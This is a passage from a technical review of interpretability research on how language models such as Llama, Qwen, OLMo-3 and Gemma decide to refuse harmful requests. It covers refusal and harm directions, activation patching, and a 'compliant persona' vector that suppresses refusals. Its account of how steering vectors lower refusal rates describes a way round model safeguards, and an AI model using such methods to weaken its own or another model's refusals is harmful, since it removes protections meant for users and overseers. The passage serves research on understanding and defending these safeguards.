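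If "No" always revealed the model's judgement, the bottom right cell would mean that adding the refusal direction convinced the model that making a bomb is harmless. More plausibly, the direction makes the model likely to say "No", whatever the word means in context. This suggests that the direction affects the model's wording rather than a decision to decline.

Zhao and colleagues accepted part of this point in an online discussion, after a reader observed that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. They said the direction may draw out refusal words in a shallow way. They also expected that the model would sometimes decline and sometimes still reply with something like "No" if the question did not prescribe two answers.

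### What the test would miss

The reply-inversion test can hide an effect of the refusal direction on recognition of harm. Let $s$ be the model's score for "Certainly" minus its score for "No". Suppose that a vector adds $h$ to $s$ by strengthening recognition of harm, and subtracts $w$ by making refusal words likely:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s + h - w.$$

If a harmless request starts at $s = -4$ and a refusal direction has $h = 3$ and $w = 5$, the new score is $-4 + 3 - 5 = -6$, so the answer stays "No". A researcher would conclude that the judgement hasn't changed, even though the vector made the request seem much more harmful.

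Reversing the answers would expose this. In a second version of the task, the model says "No" if the request could cause harm and "Certainly" if it could not. The push towards "No" then favours the harmful answer, so the vector changes that answer's score by $h + w$ = 8. In the original version, it changed the harmful answer's score by $h - w$ = −2. The average of 8 and −2 is 3, which is $h$. This calculation assumes that the push towards refusal words is equally strong in both versions. Researchers could also check the result using neutral answers such as "A" and "B", again testing both assignments.

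The test also can't distinguish harm from the appearance of harm. Probes can learn surface patterns, and the vector could similarly represent violent or criminal topics rather than harm itself and still make the model answer "Certainly." Testing the vector on safe questions that contain alarming words would help separate the two.

The result may not hold in every model. In a test of the same kind, Reblitz-Richardson at first found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B. But in a repeat of the Llama test that compared the harm vector with a random vector of equal size, the harm vector reversed no answers and moved them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. This doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues' result, since they used their own vectors and steering strengths.

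### Copying moral content between matched requests

Researchers can also find out what refusal depends on by copying only some of the information from one prompt to another. Reblitz-Richardson did this in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with 42 pairs of similarly worded requests. One request in a pair might ask how to embezzle from an employer, and the other how to handle the employer's money honestly.

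The method resembles patching a single direction, but with a growing set of directions:

1. Find directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text, and order them by how much variation each accounts for.
2. Copy the full difference between two paired prompts, and measure how far this moves the activation along a refusal direction just before the reply.
3. Copy only the part of the difference that lies along the first moral direction, then the first 3, 8 and 16.
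4. Divide each of these partial effects by the full effect.

Reblitz-Richardson did the same for a direction associated with approving or disapproving moral judgements:

| Moral directions copied | Share of effect on judgement | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5% | 3% |
| **3** | 46% | 27% |
| **8** | 59% | 22% |
| **16** | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the refusal effect, more than copying all 16 moral directions did. Random directions reproduced almost none of it. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on recognising harm and not on broader moral content.

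The comparison with random directions supports an arrow from H to refusal, and the copied values come from real prompts rather than being chosen arbitrarily. But the harm direction explains only about a third of the refusal effect. The rest could come from other aspects of harm, or from a topic or word that differs between the paired requests. The figures therefore fit the two-routes graph at least as well as a chain through one harm direction.

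The contrast between judgement and refusal is also less certain than it appears from the curves. The 95% confidence interval for the related difference between the two shares ran from −7 to 39 percentage points, which includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to tell whether the shares differ. The judgement figures come from a separate set of pairs, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the prompts.

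Matching the requests removes much of the confounding by phrasing, but the pairs are still selected by outcome. Only 19 of 48 newly written pairs passed a check that the model already distinguished between the two requests. The check is needed because the full effect could otherwise be close to zero, which would make the shares meaningless, but it limits the result to pairs that produce a clear difference. The outcome is also a position along a refusal direction, not an actual refusal. In a separate test of severity, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests.

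Other models gave different answers:

| Model | Share of effect on judgement | Share of effect on refusal | Harm direction alone, effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-3, layer 16** | 66% | 24% | 33% |
| **OLMo-3, layer 12** | 53% | 43% | Not given |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12** | 79% | 85% | 59% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | About 66% | 54% | 38% |

In Llama, moral content affected refusal as much as it affected judgement, and it affected refusal much more than the harm direction alone did. Qwen fell between Llama and OLMo, but its 19 pairs were too few to tell whether it resembles Llama. Part of the difference between OLMo and Llama comes from the choice of layer, since OLMo's gap between judgement and refusal shrinks from 42 points at layer 16 to 10 at layer 12. Chua and colleagues found that harm and refusal were most closely aligned in Llama at around layer 12 as well.

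In Llama, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions barely changed it. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction at one layer did not measurably affect moral judgement, but removing the judgement direction at that layer did affect refusal. Of 100 requests, the model then refused 12 that it had answered before, and answered none that it had refused before. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether judgement contributes to refusal or the judgement direction only overlaps with something else that does.

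For GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the evidence that refusal follows harm is only correlational. At the last instruction token, the refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977, but they came from overlapping sets of prompts, which made a high similarity almost inevitable. During the model's written reasoning, the similarity was 0.49. Reblitz-Richardson also inserted reasoning that described seven harmless requests as harmful, and the model refused all of them. However, an example of the inserted text also includes the conclusion that the model should decline, so the experiment may have changed both the model's judgment of harm and its decision to refuse.

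### Features for harm and features for refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for a causal link from harm to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used an approximation to activation patching to select features for each of seven categories of harmful request. They called features selected for every category "refusal features" and those selected for only some categories "harm features".

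They then forced the harm features to strongly negative values and measured the refusal features at the template tokens:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fall in refusal features, harm features changed** | 48% | 51% |
| **Fall in refusal features, random features changed** | 5% | 19% |

The probability of opening with "I" also fell far more than it did when random features were changed. The random sets contained 100 times as many features, so the number of features changed does not explain the result. This counts against the bystander graph if the labels are right.

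The labels are the main weakness, because a feature that responds to every kind of harm would appear in all seven categories, and Yeo and colleagues would call it a refusal feature. Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do gives this labeling rule some support. But a tendency across directions doesn't establish what any one feature represents.

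Yeo and colleagues considered only features that pointed closely along the refusal direction, so forcing them negative subtracts some of that direction itself. This could lower later refusal features even if the changed features don't represent harm. The random features did not have to align with the refusal direction, so they don't control for this. A better control would use features equally aligned with the refusal direction but drawn from requests that the model declines for other reasons, such as missing information. Setting harm features to their values on a matched harmless request would also avoid negative values, which these features normally never take.

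Yeo and colleagues kept only categories in which the model refused more than 80% of requests, so few harmful prompts that the model answered could enter this experiment. In a separate comparison, they paired harmful prompts that the model answered with plainer versions that it refused. In Llama, refusal features were 40% lower on the answered versions, but harm features were only 10% lower. That fits two routes, because wording seems to affect refusal without much change in recognised harm. In Gemma, refusal features were 73% lower and harm features 49% lower, so the wording may have worked largely by reducing how much harm the model recognised. The difference between the two models' drops in harm features is more informative than the drop in refusal features, which is unsurprising in pairs chosen for their opposite outcomes.

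### Does persona come between the decision and the refusal?

A model could represent a request as harmful and begin to compute a refusal, but a later computation could keep that refusal out of the output. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* proposes that a "compliant persona" suppresses refusals in this way. Zhong and Li computed a persona vector in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with activations under the opposite instructions. Adding this vector at layer 20 greatly reduced refusals. They then removed the persona direction at various layers to see whether refusals returned.

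In Llama, removing it at layer 20 brought the refusal rate back to 96.8%, close to the original 97.4%. This sounds like strong evidence of mediation, but Zhong and Li added and removed the vector at the same layer. With $\hat{v}$ as the persona direction at length 1, adding $\alpha \hat{v}$ to an activation and then removing everything along $\hat{v}$ gives

$$(h + \alpha\hat{v}) - \big((h + \alpha\hat{v}) \cdot \hat{v}\big)\hat{v} = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\hat{v}.$$

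The added vector cancels completely, so the later layers receive what they would have received without it, except that the model's ordinary activity along that direction is also lost. Refusals return, which shows that this ordinary activity isn't needed for refusal, but their return provides little evidence about where persona normally acts.

The same reasoning explains much of the pattern across layers. Removing the direction at layer 18 did not restore refusals, because the researchers added the vector at a later layer. Removing it at layer 22 restored refusals to 86%, but removing it at layer 24 restored them to only 50%, presumably because the direction had already affected the layers in between. Removing a random direction at layer 22 had no such effect, so the removal procedure itself was not the cause.

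Another experiment gives better evidence for the order of events. With the persona vector present, adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not restore refusals, but adding it at layer 22 partly did, raising Llama's refusal rate to 43%. These results are consistent with the persona vector acting after an early refusal signal. However, the early addition also lowered Qwen's refusal rate below the rate with the persona vector alone, so it may have disrupted something else.

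The persona vector also had confounding effects. It made more than half of Llama's responses incoherent, and it pointed slightly against the refusal direction (cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen), so adding a large multiple of it would directly cancel some of that direction. Zhong and Li kept only persona examples whose responses showed the intended trait, which may have built compliance into the vector. They derived their refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts in different collections, without matching the prompts.

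If persona influences refusal without going through H, that would fit the two-routes graph with an extra arrow from persona to a point between D and R. But every condition with a removal also added the persona vector. Removing the persona direction from ordinary runs, especially on harmful prompts that the model answers, would show whether the direction affects refusal at its normal strength.

### Which graphs survive?

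The one-signal graph is the least plausible account of a whole model. It conflicts with the grouping at two token positions and with the opposite answers in the reply-inversion test. It remains plausible for some layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where harm and refusal directions align, moral content affects both refusal and judgement, and removing refusal impairs judgement. Llama may use much the same signal for both in its middle layers and separate them later.

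Adding harm directions causes refusals in three models, and copying real activation values along one of these directions moves OLMo-3 towards refusal. It is therefore also unlikely that harm directions only correlate with refusal without affecting it. Yeo and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for this, because their harm features also point towards refusal.

Telling the chain from two routes is harder. When a model answers a harmful prompt despite a high harm reading, that contradicts a chain in which H fully determines D, but not a graded chain, in which a higher H only makes refusal more likely. To tell a graded chain from two routes, a researcher could compare prompts with the same harm reading. If an alarming word or a reassuring frame still changes the refusal rate, either it affects the decision by another route or the reading misses part of H.

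A matched-pair experiment could test both these graphs and the role of wording. A researcher would copy only the harm reading from a harmful request into its harmless partner, then record whether the model refuses, how likely refusal words become, and how it answers the harm question with the answer options in each order. Repeating the experiment while holding the activation along the refusal direction at its value for the harmless request would show how much of the effect passes through that direction. If refusals still increased, recognition of harm would have a route to refusal that the usual refusal direction does not capture.
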